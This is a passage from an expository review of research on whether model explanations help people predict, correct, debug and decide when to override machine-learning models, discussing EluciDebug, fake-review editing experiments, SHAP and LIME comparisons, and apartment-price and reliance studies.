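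A list of features isn't always enough. A student can assume that another course in a weak subject won't count against her, so she doesn't need to be told whether to take more courses or fewer. But a bank customer who learns only that her number of credit accounts mattered doesn't know whether to open one or close one. Participants also liked reason codes least in every experiment, even those in which they did better with them.

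### Repairing a model through its explanation

EluciDebug, the email-sorting system mentioned earlier, lets people change the model itself. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues built it on the principle that people should be able to correct a model by correcting its explanations (*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, 2015). It sorts messages into two folders, which were hockey and baseball in their experiment.

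For each message, the user sees the words that influenced the decision. A word's colour shows which folder it makes more likely, and its size shows how strongly. A chart below the words shows how many messages each folder holds, because the model is more likely to choose the fuller folder. The model's confidence appears below the chart. Another panel shows two bars for every word the model uses, one for each folder. The user can add or remove words, drag the bars up or down, move a message to the right folder, and undo any of these changes.

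The model is a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies together the probabilities of a message's words in each folder. It estimates the probability of word *n* in folder *c* by counting:

$$P(w_n \mid c) = \frac{p_{nc} + F_{nc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}}$$

Here $F_{nc}$ is how often the word has appeared in that folder, and $p_{nc}$ is a number of imaginary extra appearances, normally 1, that keeps every probability above zero. When the user drags a bar up, EluciDebug increases $p_{nc}$.

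Suppose the model uses ten words, which have appeared 90 times in total in the hockey folder, and four of those appearances are of "stanley". Its probability is (1 + 4)/(10 + 90) = 5%. If the user raises its imaginary appearances from 1 to 16, the probability becomes (16 + 4)/(25 + 90), or about 17%. The larger denominator also lowers the hockey probability of every other word, even though the user didn't change those words. For example, a word with nine real appearances falls from 10% to 8.7%.

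After every change, EluciDebug shows such consequences with arrows where the model's confidence has gone up or down and a grey background on messages that have switched folders. As the user sorts more messages, EluciDebug also increases the imaginary appearances in proportion, so that new data don't gradually outweigh her corrections.

Kulesza and colleagues tested the system on 77 people with little or no programming experience. Each started with five sorted messages per folder and 1,185 unsorted ones, and had 30 minutes to make the model as accurate as possible. Forty people used the full system, while the other 37 used a version without explanations or word controls and could only sort messages.

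| | Full system | Sorting only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sorted | 47 | 182 |
| Words added | 34.5 | not possible |
| Accuracy (F1), using the selected words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy (F1), using every word in the sorted messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the messages that belong in a folder and keeps more of the others out. The model that participants worked with used only a limited set of words. With that model, people using the full system got higher F1 scores than people without explanations, and each of their actions improved the model about twice as much. But when the researchers later retrained the models on every word in the messages that people had sorted, the people without explanations had the higher scores. They had sorted nearly four times as many messages, and with enough examples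 the model could learn the useful words without being told them. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that the best system would probably combine both kinds of correction.

The comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from the explanations, because the other group also lacked the word controls. People who could add "puck" to the hockey list without seeing why the model had sorted a message might have done just as well. The researchers measured understanding by asking people where the model would put 12 short messages, and why. The group that had used the full system could look up important words in a panel while answering, whereas the other group had to guess them, which makes the difference in understanding less impressive. Even with the panel, the first group scored only 1.8 out of 8 on the effect of folder size. Across both groups, people who understood the model better tended to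 have more accurate models, but the correlation was only 0.28.

### How much does a person need to understand?

An earlier experiment gave everyone the same controls and varied only the explanation. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) had 62 people use an internet radio for five days. They could correct its choice of music by rating songs, telling it to prefer or avoid music with certain descriptions, or excluding songs, such as everything from the 1980s. All 62 learned how to use the controls. Thirty also had a 15-minute lesson on how the radio worked, including how it measured how similar artists were and where its descriptions of them came from.

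The lesson clearly improved people's understanding, which the researchers measured by asking them which of four actions would best achieve a given aim. The difference remained five days later. People without the lesson learned little more from using the radio, although they became more confident that they understood it.

Yet neither the lesson nor a better understanding at the end made people significantly more satisfied with the music. How much a person's understanding improved over the five days mattered more. People who improved most were more likely to say that correcting the radio had been worth the effort, but improvement explained only 7% of the variation in their answers. The link between improvement and satisfaction just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053), so the paper's abstract slightly overstates the result when it says these people were "significantly more likely" to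 get the radio working to their satisfaction.

The direction of causation is uncertain too. Better understanding may have led to better corrections, or people may have learned from corrections that happened to work. Satisfaction is also a rough measure of success, because some people wanted music by artists who weren't in the library, and no correction could have helped them.

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) looked at what such an explanation should include. It distinguished soundness, how truthful each part of an explanation is, from completeness, how much of the system the explanation covers. For example, an explanation is less sound if it describes a hundred decision trees as a single simple rule, and less complete if it leaves out where the list of artists came from.

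Seventeen people received song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness and completeness. Those whose explanations were highly sound and highly complete got three of the four best scores for understanding. People with sound but incomplete explanations scored among the worst. They focused mostly on the complicated reasons for individual songs and learned less about the overall process. Simplified but complete explanations were easier to learn from, but people trusted them least, because a single reason such as loudness seemed too simple to be true.

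With four or five people in each group, these results are only suggestive, and nobody tried to repair anything. But at some point every participant assumed that the system used information it didn't have, such as the lyrics or the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a complete list of what it used. This mistake would matter a great deal for repair, because a person who makes it will try to correct the system using something that has no effect on it.

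People may also have little reason to study an explanation they can't act on. Kulesza and colleagues cite research by Bunt and colleagues, who found that users with no direct control over a system's reasoning had very little interest in any kind of explanation.

### Models without a dial for each word

EluciDebug can offer an adjustable bar for the word "stanley" because a naive Bayes model keeps a separate number for each word. A neural network spreads what it has learned over many numbers, none of which belongs to a single word. Even when an explanation correctly shows that the network relies on a watermark in its training photographs, no single setting can be changed to reduce that reliance.

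Later methods therefore change the model indirectly. Teso and colleagues describe several in which the user corrects a feature attribution, for example by marking the watermark as irrelevant. Some methods turn this correction into new training data, while others retrain the model with a penalty for relying on the marked part. Either way, the user specifies what should change and the training process determines how, so she has to check afterwards what else has changed.

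Another solution is to build the model so that people can adjust its intermediate estimates. A concept bottleneck model first estimates a set of concepts chosen by experts, then calculates its output from those estimates alone. A model that grades arthritis from a knee X-ray might first estimate whether there are bone spurs and how narrow the joint is. If a doctor sees that it has mistaken a shadow for a bone spur, she can correct that estimate and get a new grade. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Koh and colleagues (2020) in which such corrections made grades for knee X-rays significantly more accurate. Koh and colleagues simulated the doctor by putting in the correct values already recorded for each X-ray, so the experiments don't measure how often a doctor would make accurate corrections.

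A correction of this kind fixes one output but doesn't change the model, so another shadow may cause the same mistake. It also depends on experts choosing the right concepts in advance, and Lee and colleagues note that these concepts don't transfer easily to other tasks or, in some cases, even to other datasets.

### Finding the fault

People have to notice that something is wrong with a model before they can repair it. This was easy in EluciDebug, where people knew about hockey and could read a list of every word the model used, but it is harder when the model could have any kind of fault.

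Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, introduced faults into image classifiers. Feature attributions could reveal when a model relied on the background of its pictures, but they didn't reliably identify mislabelled training pictures. Some methods produced much the same heat maps even after the researchers replaced the weights in the upper layers of a trained network with random numbers. People who used attributions to decide whether a model was defective mostly failed, and relied instead on whether its outputs looked right.

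In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained models to rely on spurious clues and tested whether explanations would reveal the clue to someone who didn't already know what it was. They tried feature attributions, concept-based explanations, and lists of the most influential training examples. None worked well, and they did worst on clues that are hard to see in a heat map, such as a slight blur. Attributions also sometimes pointed to a clue that the model didn't use, which could lead an engineer to try to fix a problem the model didn't have.

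Professional data scientists also make such errors. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using two explanation tools, one of them SHAP, to look for common problems in data and models. They then surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

Finding the part of a network involved in a fault is not enough to repair it. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, where the word for "the" depends on gender. Every doctor in its training data is a man. A neuron, one of the network's small computing units, becomes active whenever the model chooses the masculine "el" for a doctor. It could be responding to the word "doctor", which would be a bias, or to information that the person is male, which the model needs. An engineer can't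 tell which from the training data, because the two always occur together. If she removes the neuron to stop the model assuming that doctors are men, she may also make it mistranslate sentences that say the doctor is a man. She could find out what the neuron responds to by testing it on sentences about female doctors and about men in other jobs.

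## What happens when the same explanation is tested for both purposes?

Most studies of explanations test either prediction or control, and their results are hard to compare because they use different models and participants. Arora and colleagues tested both in one experiment. Their 173 participants guessed whether a model would classify a hotel review as genuine or fake, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence in its classification.

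### Guessing a verdict and changing it

The researchers chose fake reviews because people have few reliable intuitions about them. People can tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones only about 60% of the time. In the experiment, a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word, was right 88% of the time, and BERT, an early language model, was right 90% of the time.

Participants each worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with a test review after every two training reviews. In training, they read a review and guessed the model's verdict. They then saw the real verdict, the model's confidence in it and, unless they were in a group without explanations, highlights on the words that mattered most. They had three minutes to edit the review, and the task ended early if they flipped the verdict. The verdict, confidence and highlights changed as they typed. For test reviews,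 they did the same without highlights but could still see the confidence change.

Participants could paraphrase the review and remove or change details unrelated to the stay. For example, they could turn "My husband and I" into "We", but they couldn't add "The staff was unfriendly", because a review of a good stay still had to describe a good stay. The researchers rejected edits that broke these rules or deleted half of the words.

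The linear model's highlights came from its own word weights. For BERT, the researchers compared four explanations:

- highlights from LIME
- highlights from Integrated Gradients
- highlights from a linear "student" model, which the researchers trained to imitate BERT and which agreed with it on 88% of about 13,700 other reviews
- the student's highlights together with a list of 40 cue words, the 20 that counted most towards each verdict

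In the table, the guesses cover all 30 reviews, while the edits cover only the test reviews.

| Model and explanation | Correct guesses | Verdicts flipped | Fall in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Linear, its own weights | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
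| BERT, student's highlights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| BERT, student's highlights and cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

People who had studied the cue words flipped two and a half times as many of BERT's verdicts as people without explanations, but they were no better at guessing what the verdicts would be. No other explanation clearly helped people flip verdicts in the test phase, and none clearly improved their guesses.

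Several explanations had looked much better in training. With the linear model's weights on screen, people flipped 37% of its verdicts, compared with 8% for people without them. That advantage almost disappeared when the highlights were gone, so people had mostly been following the highlights without remembering what the highlighted words had in common. They also followed unhelpful highlights. People with LIME chose their first word to replace from the most strongly highlighted fifth 67% of the time, the highest share for any explanation, but LIME didn't help them weaken the verdict.

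The paper is inconsistent about the linear model. In the text, people who had seen the weights reduced the model's confidence by 3.0 points more than people who hadn't, with p below 0.05. In the table of estimates, the difference is 2.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 6.0, and is marked as significant only at the 0.1 level. This is weak evidence of a benefit, although the abstract presents it as a finding. The evidence for the cue words' effect on flips is much stronger, with an estimate of 18.7 points and an interval from 10.8 to 26.6.

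### Why the cue words didn't help people predict

The result fits Arora and colleagues' reason for adding the editing task, which was that people may be able to use a few associations to edit a review even if they can't predict the verdict. For example, suppose a linear model calls a review fake if its words' weights add up to more than zero, and "my" has a weight of 3. One review contains "my" once, and its other words add up to −5, so the total is −2 and the verdict is "genuine". A person who knows only about "my" would guess "fake". But once she has seen the verdict, she can add a second "my", which raises the total to +1 and changes the verdict to "fake".

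People did use the list in this way. In the test phase, 18% of their insertions and 17% of their deletions contained a cue word.

The guessing test may also have missed some of what people learned, because its score includes guesses from the start of the session, before people had seen any explanations. The estimated effect of the cue words on guessing is −1.7 points, with an interval from −6.9 to +3.6. If people learned nothing useful until halfway through, a gain of about 7 points in the second half would still fit these figures, but a gain as large as the one in flips would be hard to reconcile with them. A weaker reason for doubt is that a guess is only right or wrong, while a fall in confidence can be large or small. Flips are also all or nothing, and the cue words clearly increased them.

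The editing task also gave people several chances. They made about 7.5 edits per review and could see the model's confidence after each one. If every edit had the same independent chance of flipping the verdict, raising that chance from 1.8% to 4.9% would raise flips from 12% to 32%. Real edits build on each other, so this is only a rough illustration, but it suggests that a little extra knowledge has a larger effect when people can keep trying. They may also have put more effort into editing, since a flip earned them 20 cents and a correct guess only 10.

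*From Attribution to Action* gives a more extreme example of control through trial and error. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) asked eight experts to investigate two faults in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. One fault was that writing in a picture could override what the picture showed. The experts could turn individual components of the model's internal activity up or down and immediately see the new output. All eight corrected both faults, although one hadn't identified the fault involving writing. The experts didn't have to predict any outputs, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations would have helped with prediction.

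Arora and colleagues could have separated knowledge from trial and error by asking people which of two edits would reduce the model's confidence more, without letting them try either. If the cue words had helped people answer that question too, people would have learned something about the model that the guessing test didn't detect.

The experiment shows that an explanation can help people control a model without helping them predict it. Adding the cue words to the student's highlights increased flips from 21% to 32%, while correct guesses fell from 60.5% to 55.7%. The cue words might have made prediction harder, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because the intervals for the two guessing scores overlap and neither score differs significantly from that of people without explanations.

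### When the best explanation changes with the task

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) compared explanations on three tasks. For the first, predicting a model's output, they used Hase and Bansal's results for income records. For the other two, they recruited people online, 20 for each explanation. Each recruit answered 15 practice questions with feedback, then 15 test questions without it.

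One of these tasks used "what if" questions. Participants saw the height and length of a piece of furniture and the price a model predicted for it, and judged whether making it longer would raise the predicted price. In some models the price rose with length and then fell, while in others it fell and then rose. Each question came from a different model, so nobody could do well by learning how one model behaved.

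In the other task, participants looked for a fault that Kaur and colleagues had used in their study of data scientists. In a set of income records, some high earners' missing ages were replaced with the average age, 38. A model trained on these records can learn to associate being exactly 38 with a high income. Participants saw charts based on 1,000 people's records and had to say whether the system had a bug.

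Besides LIME and SHAP, Chen and colleagues tested a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature and so can show each feature's contribution directly. They also trained an algorithm to do each task with the same explanations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for people and then for the algorithm.

| Explanation | Predict the output | Answer "what if" | Spot the fault |
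|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 81.9 / 100 | 69.4 / 99.7 | 48.0 / 75.9 |
| SHAP | no people / 99.3 | 41.4 / 64.9 | 67.4 / 100 |
| GAM | no people / 98.8 | 45.7 / 63.5 | 64.4 / 100 |
| None | 70.7 / 88.7 | 48.6 / 60.3 | 40.7 / 67.3 |

LIME was the only explanation that helped people answer the "what if" questions, and only SHAP and GAM helped them spot the fault.

LIME suits the "what if" questions because the slope of its straight-line fit shows which way the price will move. A SHAP value is a comparison with an average, so it can be positive whichever way the price will move. In a pilot study, the instructions described a positive score as contributing to a high price. Many people took this to mean that a longer item would cost more, so the researchers cut the description from the main study and let people work out a strategy from the feedback.

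The SHAP group scored 41.4%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing, even allowing for the margin of error of 6 points. This may be due to chance rather than to SHAP misleading people. The researchers generated the questions so that a positive SHAP score went with a rising price about half the time, so anyone who simply followed the sign should have scored about 50%. The group's result also didn't differ significantly from that of people without an explanation.

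A comparison with the average is more useful for spotting the fault. The model gives people aged 38 more credit for their age than people aged 37 or 39, so a chart of SHAP values against age should show a jump at 38. LIME's straight line probably smooths out this jump because it has to fit a range of ages.

With only 20 people per group, the margins of error range from 5 to 12 points, and SHAP's lead over LIME on the fault is only just significant (p = 0.041). The evidence for the reversal as a whole is stronger. LIME was 28 points ahead of SHAP on one task and 19 points behind on the other, a swing of 47 points, with a margin of error of about 19 points when the published margins are combined.

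However, the two tasks differed in more than their purpose. The furniture had two features and people judged one item at a time, while the income records had many features and people looked at charts of 1,000 cases. Neither task required people to change anything. The "what if" question is a form of counterfactual simulation, and spotting a fault is only the first step in repairing it. The reversal is therefore between two kinds of knowledge that people may need before they act.

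### Missing information or difficult information?

An explanation can fail because it doesn't contain the answer or because people can't find the answer in it. Chen and colleagues used their algorithm, a small neural network, to tell these cases apart. The network received the same information as the participants, learned from examples with the correct answers, and then answered new questions. If it fails even after many examples, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information. If it succeeds where people fail, the explanation contains the information but people have trouble using it.

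On the "what if" questions, the network scored 65% with SHAP after 1,000 examples and 60% with no explanation, so SHAP contained little of the information needed to answer them. With LIME, the network scored 93% after only four examples, so people scored 69% because they had difficulty using the explanation. Their scores also varied widely, because many learned to use LIME's weights and others never did.

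The amount of information about the fault depended on how many records the network received. It detected the fault 63% of the time with SHAP values for one person, 84% with ten people and almost 100% with a hundred. A jump at age 38 is visible only across many people, so the researchers gave participants charts covering 1,000 people. Even then, participants scored 67%, compared with 100% for the network.

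The first task is a less convincing test of the method because the network received LIME's explanation of the same case whose output it had to predict, including LIME's own estimate of that output. When the network received only the weights from the explanation, its score fell from 100% to 96%. Hase and Bansal's participants had a harder task because they had to predict without seeing the explanation.

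Unlike a small network trained from scratch, a language model in the same role can rely on outside knowledge instead of the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* therefore builds on ConSim, a framework in which researchers anonymise the task to make the language model use the explanation.

In Chen and colleagues' study, LIME gave people little help in spotting the fault, but they did no worse with it than with the model's predictions alone. These results don't show that being good for one task makes an explanation bad for another. To find such a trade-off, researchers would have to improve an explanation for one task and then measure whether it had become less useful for the other. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) comes closer to this by comparing explanations designed to have different properties.

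### Later tests of both purposes

Sometimes explanations help with neither task. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) tested whether explanations of image models helped people choose between models or perform counterfactual simulation. None had a significant effect on either. Even "oracle" explanations, which the researchers had expected to work well, made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that people concentrated on individual pictures and missed simple patterns across them.

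*Show Me How* (2025) reports on 34 people who used a chatbot that gave counterfactual explanations. Of these, 94% completed a task about how to get a different result, and 88% completed a "what if" task. But the study compared novices with better-informed users, so these figures don't show how much the explanations contributed.

Prediction and control can also improve together when people edit the explanation. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) showed 43 students a neural network's decisions as a decision tree, a flow chart of simple tests such as whether a house is more than 30 years old. One group could only read the tree. Another could rewrite it, which changed the network to match. A third could rewrite it and also ask the system to improve their rules.

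The researchers had first taught all the students a guideline based on one part of the data and trained the network on another part, so the students and the network initially disagreed. The table averages the results across decisions about incomes, house prices and heart disease.

| | Read only | Edit alone | Edit with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the network, with the tree visible | 71% | 90% | 91% |
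| Network's accuracy on data that fit the guideline | 50% | 71% | 76% |
| Network's accuracy on its original data | 79% | 60% | 70% |

Students who could edit the tree made the network fit the guideline better and also predicted the network better. One said, "I know the rule well because I created it." But their edits had moved the network towards a guideline they already knew, which made it easier to predict. The experiment doesn't show whether editing would help people predict a network that stayed the same. Changing the network to fit other data lowered its accuracy on the original data, but that isn't evidence that control harms prediction.

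### Tests with current language models

Many recent experiments with language models test explanations for only one purpose. Hong and Roth, for example, asked people to predict GPT-4's answers but not to change them. No experiment yet seems to have asked people to use the same explanation of a current language model first to predict its outputs and then to change them.

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested explanations in two ways. They studied how a language model's behaviour changed as it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest. They used other AI models to write short descriptions of these changes, such as that the model increasingly adopted the manner of an emperor. In the first test, 32 people saw pairs of game extracts and judged which came from later in training. The description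 about emperors improved their accuracy by 35 points, but one about switching to foreign languages reduced it by 28, partly because some extracts contained no foreign words.

In the second test, the researchers added ten descriptions to the instructions of a model that hadn't trained on the game. Its average score rose 14%, from 38.2 to 43.7. The paper reports a p-value of 0.006, which fits its averages and spreads if the model played 20 games with the descriptions and 20 without. But the text gives ten of each, which would put the p-value slightly above 0.05. Even if the improvement is real, we can't tell whether the descriptions that helped people were the ones that helped the model, because the people judged them one at a time and the model received all ten at once.

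*Would this change your answer?* is a closer parallel to SHAP's mixed results, with AI agents in place of people. The researchers looked for odd behaviour in real conversations and tested what caused it. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B claimed in 26 of 30 attempts that a piece of code returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

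An agent then had to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour, and it could consult one of three tools that describe the model's internal activity in words. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions, although the same kinds of tools had helped agents find unusual behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into models.

The researchers think this is because a planted behaviour often leaves something out of place in the model's activity, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. An agent can notice the word without knowing what triggers the behaviour. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is usually something in the prompt. The tools' descriptions nearly always mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, one tool's descriptions explicitly stated the connection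 only 0.6% of the time.

The successes and failures came from different models and different kinds of behaviour, so the task may not be the only reason for the contrast. The tools' advantage in finding planted behaviour is also limited. *AuditBench* (2026) tested an agent on 56 models with hidden behaviours and found that tools for looking inside a model could help, but the agent did best with tools that only sent the model prompts and read its answers. Some tools that worked well when tested on their own didn't help the agent.

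## Do explanations help people judge when to trust or override a model?

Overruling a model is a form of control that requires knowing when the model is wrong as well as what it will output. A loan officer who knows that the bank's model rejects nearly everyone under 21 can predict that it will reject a 20-year-old. But he should overrule it only if this applicant would probably repay the loan, which he can't learn from the pattern of rejections.

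When there are only two options, a person should override the model if it is more likely to be wrong than right about that case. An explanation could help by showing that the model relied on something irrelevant, or by helping the person work out the right answer themselves. It could also mislead them by making a wrong answer look well supported.

### Measuring reliance

Over-reliance is accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Suppose a model makes 100 loan decisions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and a loan officer accepts 72 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. His under-reliance is 8 out of 80, or 10%, and his over-reliance is 12 out of 20, or 60%. He ends up with 72 + 8 = 80 right decisions, the same number as if he had accepted everything, because he corrected eight of the model's mistakes and introduced eight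 of his own.

Suppose the bank adds explanations that make him more likely to agree with the model, and he now accepts 76 of its right decisions and 16 of its wrong ones. His under-reliance falls to 5% and his over-reliance rises to 80%, but he still gets 80 decisions right. A study that measured only his accuracy would show no effect from the explanations, even though they changed eight of his decisions.

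Trust calibration is how closely people's reliance on a model matches how often it is right. The explanations did not improve the officer's calibration, because he became more trusting of both right and wrong decisions.

For numerical outputs, the weight of advice mentioned earlier has a simple formula. If $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $u_2$ her final one and $m$ the model's prediction, then

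$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Suppose a model values an apartment at $1.2 million. One person first guesses $1.1 million and doesn't change her mind, so her weight of advice is 0. Another first guesses $700,000 and then moves to $1.1 million. He has moved $400,000 of the $500,000 between his first guess and the model's prediction, so his weight of advice is 0.8. Both end up $100,000 from the model's prediction, but only the second person was influenced by it.

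### A model that people could predict but not correct

The apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested both prediction and overriding, on 3,800 people. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment in a New York neighbourhood, such as its size and its distance from the subway, and a model's prediction of its price. The model used either two of the facts or all eight, and only some people saw the numbers it multiplied them by. People saw the predictions rounded to the nearest $100,000. After rounding, the two versions gave the same prediction for every apartment but one, so almost any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

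The two-feature model was simple enough to work out by hand:

$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000$$

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. For each of these, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. A comparison group had no model. As expected, people who could see the workings of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best (p < 0.001).

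This skill didn't help them use the model. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the people, so they would have done best to copy it. But those who could see how the simple model worked followed it no more closely than those who were given an eight-feature model with its workings hidden.

The researchers made up the last apartment, number 12, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it predicted about $1.5 million. People who could see the model's workings gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). The apartment has no true price, but people without a model gave lower estimates than people with one.

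Apartment 11 was a real one-bedroom flat with two bathrooms that sold for $649,000. The two-feature model predicted $1.19 million, and people who saw any version of the model estimated the sale price less accurately than people who saw none. The evidence on showing the model's workings is less clear here. People who saw the workings made significantly worse estimates of the sale price, but their estimates were not significantly closer to the model's prediction. These results are hard to reconcile, because an estimate between the sale price and the prediction gets closer to one as it moves away from the other.

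A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, gave much the same results, including the one for apartment 12.

### Why seeing the workings made people worse at correcting errors

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they learned about the model, and revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This time, people who saw the model's workings corrected its large errors as well as everyone else. Weight of advice also didn't differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. It also didn't matter whether the researchers attributed the hidden model's predictions to a model or to a "human expert".

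Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two possible reasons for the change. One was information overload. People who estimated the prices first could notice the odd number of bathrooms before a display full of numbers distracted them. The other was anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their next estimate towards it. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their own guess of the model's prediction still on the screen, so those who were good at predicting the model had an inflated price in front of them. If anchoring were the main reason, being able to predict the model would itself have made people worse at overruling it.

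In the fourth experiment, 800 people used only the two-feature model and no longer had to guess its predictions. Those who saw its workings still corrected it less than those who didn't, both on the apartment with three bathrooms and on an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet (p < 0.001 for each). Anchoring on their own guesses therefore can't fully explain the difference.

Half the people in this experiment also saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among them, seeing the model's workings made no significant difference (p = 0.996 for one apartment and 0.101 for the other). This is consistent with information overload but doesn't prove it, because the message would help anyone who had missed the extra bathrooms, whatever the reason. The second p-value is also consistent with a small remaining effect.

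In a pilot for the third experiment, people estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction for it, but after seeing its predictions for earlier apartments. Those who had seen the simple model's workings began to give first estimates close to its predictions, probably because they had learned the prices it assigned to bathrooms and floor space. This is useful if the model is right, but it makes people less able to check the model independently.

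Showing people the workings of a complicated model made them worse at predicting it as well as at correcting it, so people don't gain one ability by losing the other. The eight-feature model with visible workings was the hardest of the four versions to predict. People who saw it also strayed furthest from its predictions on ordinary apartments and made the least accurate estimates, although the researchers hadn't planned these comparisons in advance.

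Seeing the model's workings did help the researchers find its errors. They designed the apartment with three bathrooms after noticing how much the model added to the price for each bathroom. They had time to study the model and were looking for a weakness, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another.

### Why a prediction test can favour the wrong explanation

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, tested two kinds of explanation in both a prediction task and a decision task. The question was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on a photographed plate of food. A simulated AI gave the right answer 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four plates the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

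In the prediction test, 183 people who knew the true fat content predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either explanation, and 62% said they would prefer to work with the AI that showed similar plates.

In the other experiment, 102 people had to judge the food themselves. Those who were given explanations saw one kind in each half of the session. This time 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more. Yet when the AI was wrong, they accepted its answer 52% of the time if it listed ingredients and 37% of the time if it showed similar plates. When the AI was right, people were about equally accurate with either explanation.

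The prediction test therefore missed a difference that mattered for overriding, and people doing the real task preferred the worse explanation. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because people have to study an explanation to predict an AI's answer from it, but when judging food they can glance at the AI's answer without studying the explanation. A small follow-up study supports this. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, which made them pay more attention to the explanations, eight preferred similar plates, as most people had in the prediction test.

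The study also shows how much the measured benefit of explanations depends on the comparison group. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its answers alone, and 74% with its answers and explanations. If the researchers had compared only the first and last groups, they would have attributed a 28-point gain to the explanations, although 22 of those points came from the answers. Even with explanations, people did no better than the AI would have done by itself. Only 19 people saw answers without explanations, but the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

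### Explanations that persuade

Many earlier studies found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that the AI in these studies was usually much better than the people. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people helped by the AI 75%. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often will improve their scores, even if they learn nothing about when the AI is wrong.

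They therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 people. In two tasks, people judged whether reviews were positive, with beer reviews in one and book reviews in the other. In the third, they answered logic questions from the entrance exam for American law schools. Some people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted important words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a logic question.

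On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone 84%. Together they scored 89% when people saw the AI's confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights that supported its answer. Explanations, even those written by a person, did not significantly improve on showing confidence alone in any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the example of the loan officer.

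Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5 points better than people who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy for people to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that after seeing a few of them, people learned to rely on the AI less.

The researchers also tried presenting the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often, as intended, but their decisions didn't significantly improve. They still had to find the right answer themselves, and they had no warning about mistakes the AI made with high confidence.

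Confidence may be hard to beat because it estimates how likely the AI is to be wrong, which is what the person needs to know. Some people made simple rules from it, such as accepting any answer above 85%. Highlighted words show evidence for the AI's answer, but a wrong answer can also have many words in its favour.

Explanations may not help professionals make better decisions. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment in which fraud analysts judged real online purchases. The analysts saw a model's fraud score, either alone or with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter. None of the explanations improved their decisions.

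The same article describes a test of highlights for matching academic papers to suitable reviewers. Most people who saw highlights from standard explanation methods thought they were helpful, but they made worse decisions than people who saw only the model's scores. Another tool improved decisions by highlighting similar passages in the paper and the reviewer's past work, without trying to show how the model had reached its score. This evidence about the match helped people decide whether to accept it more than explanations of the model did.

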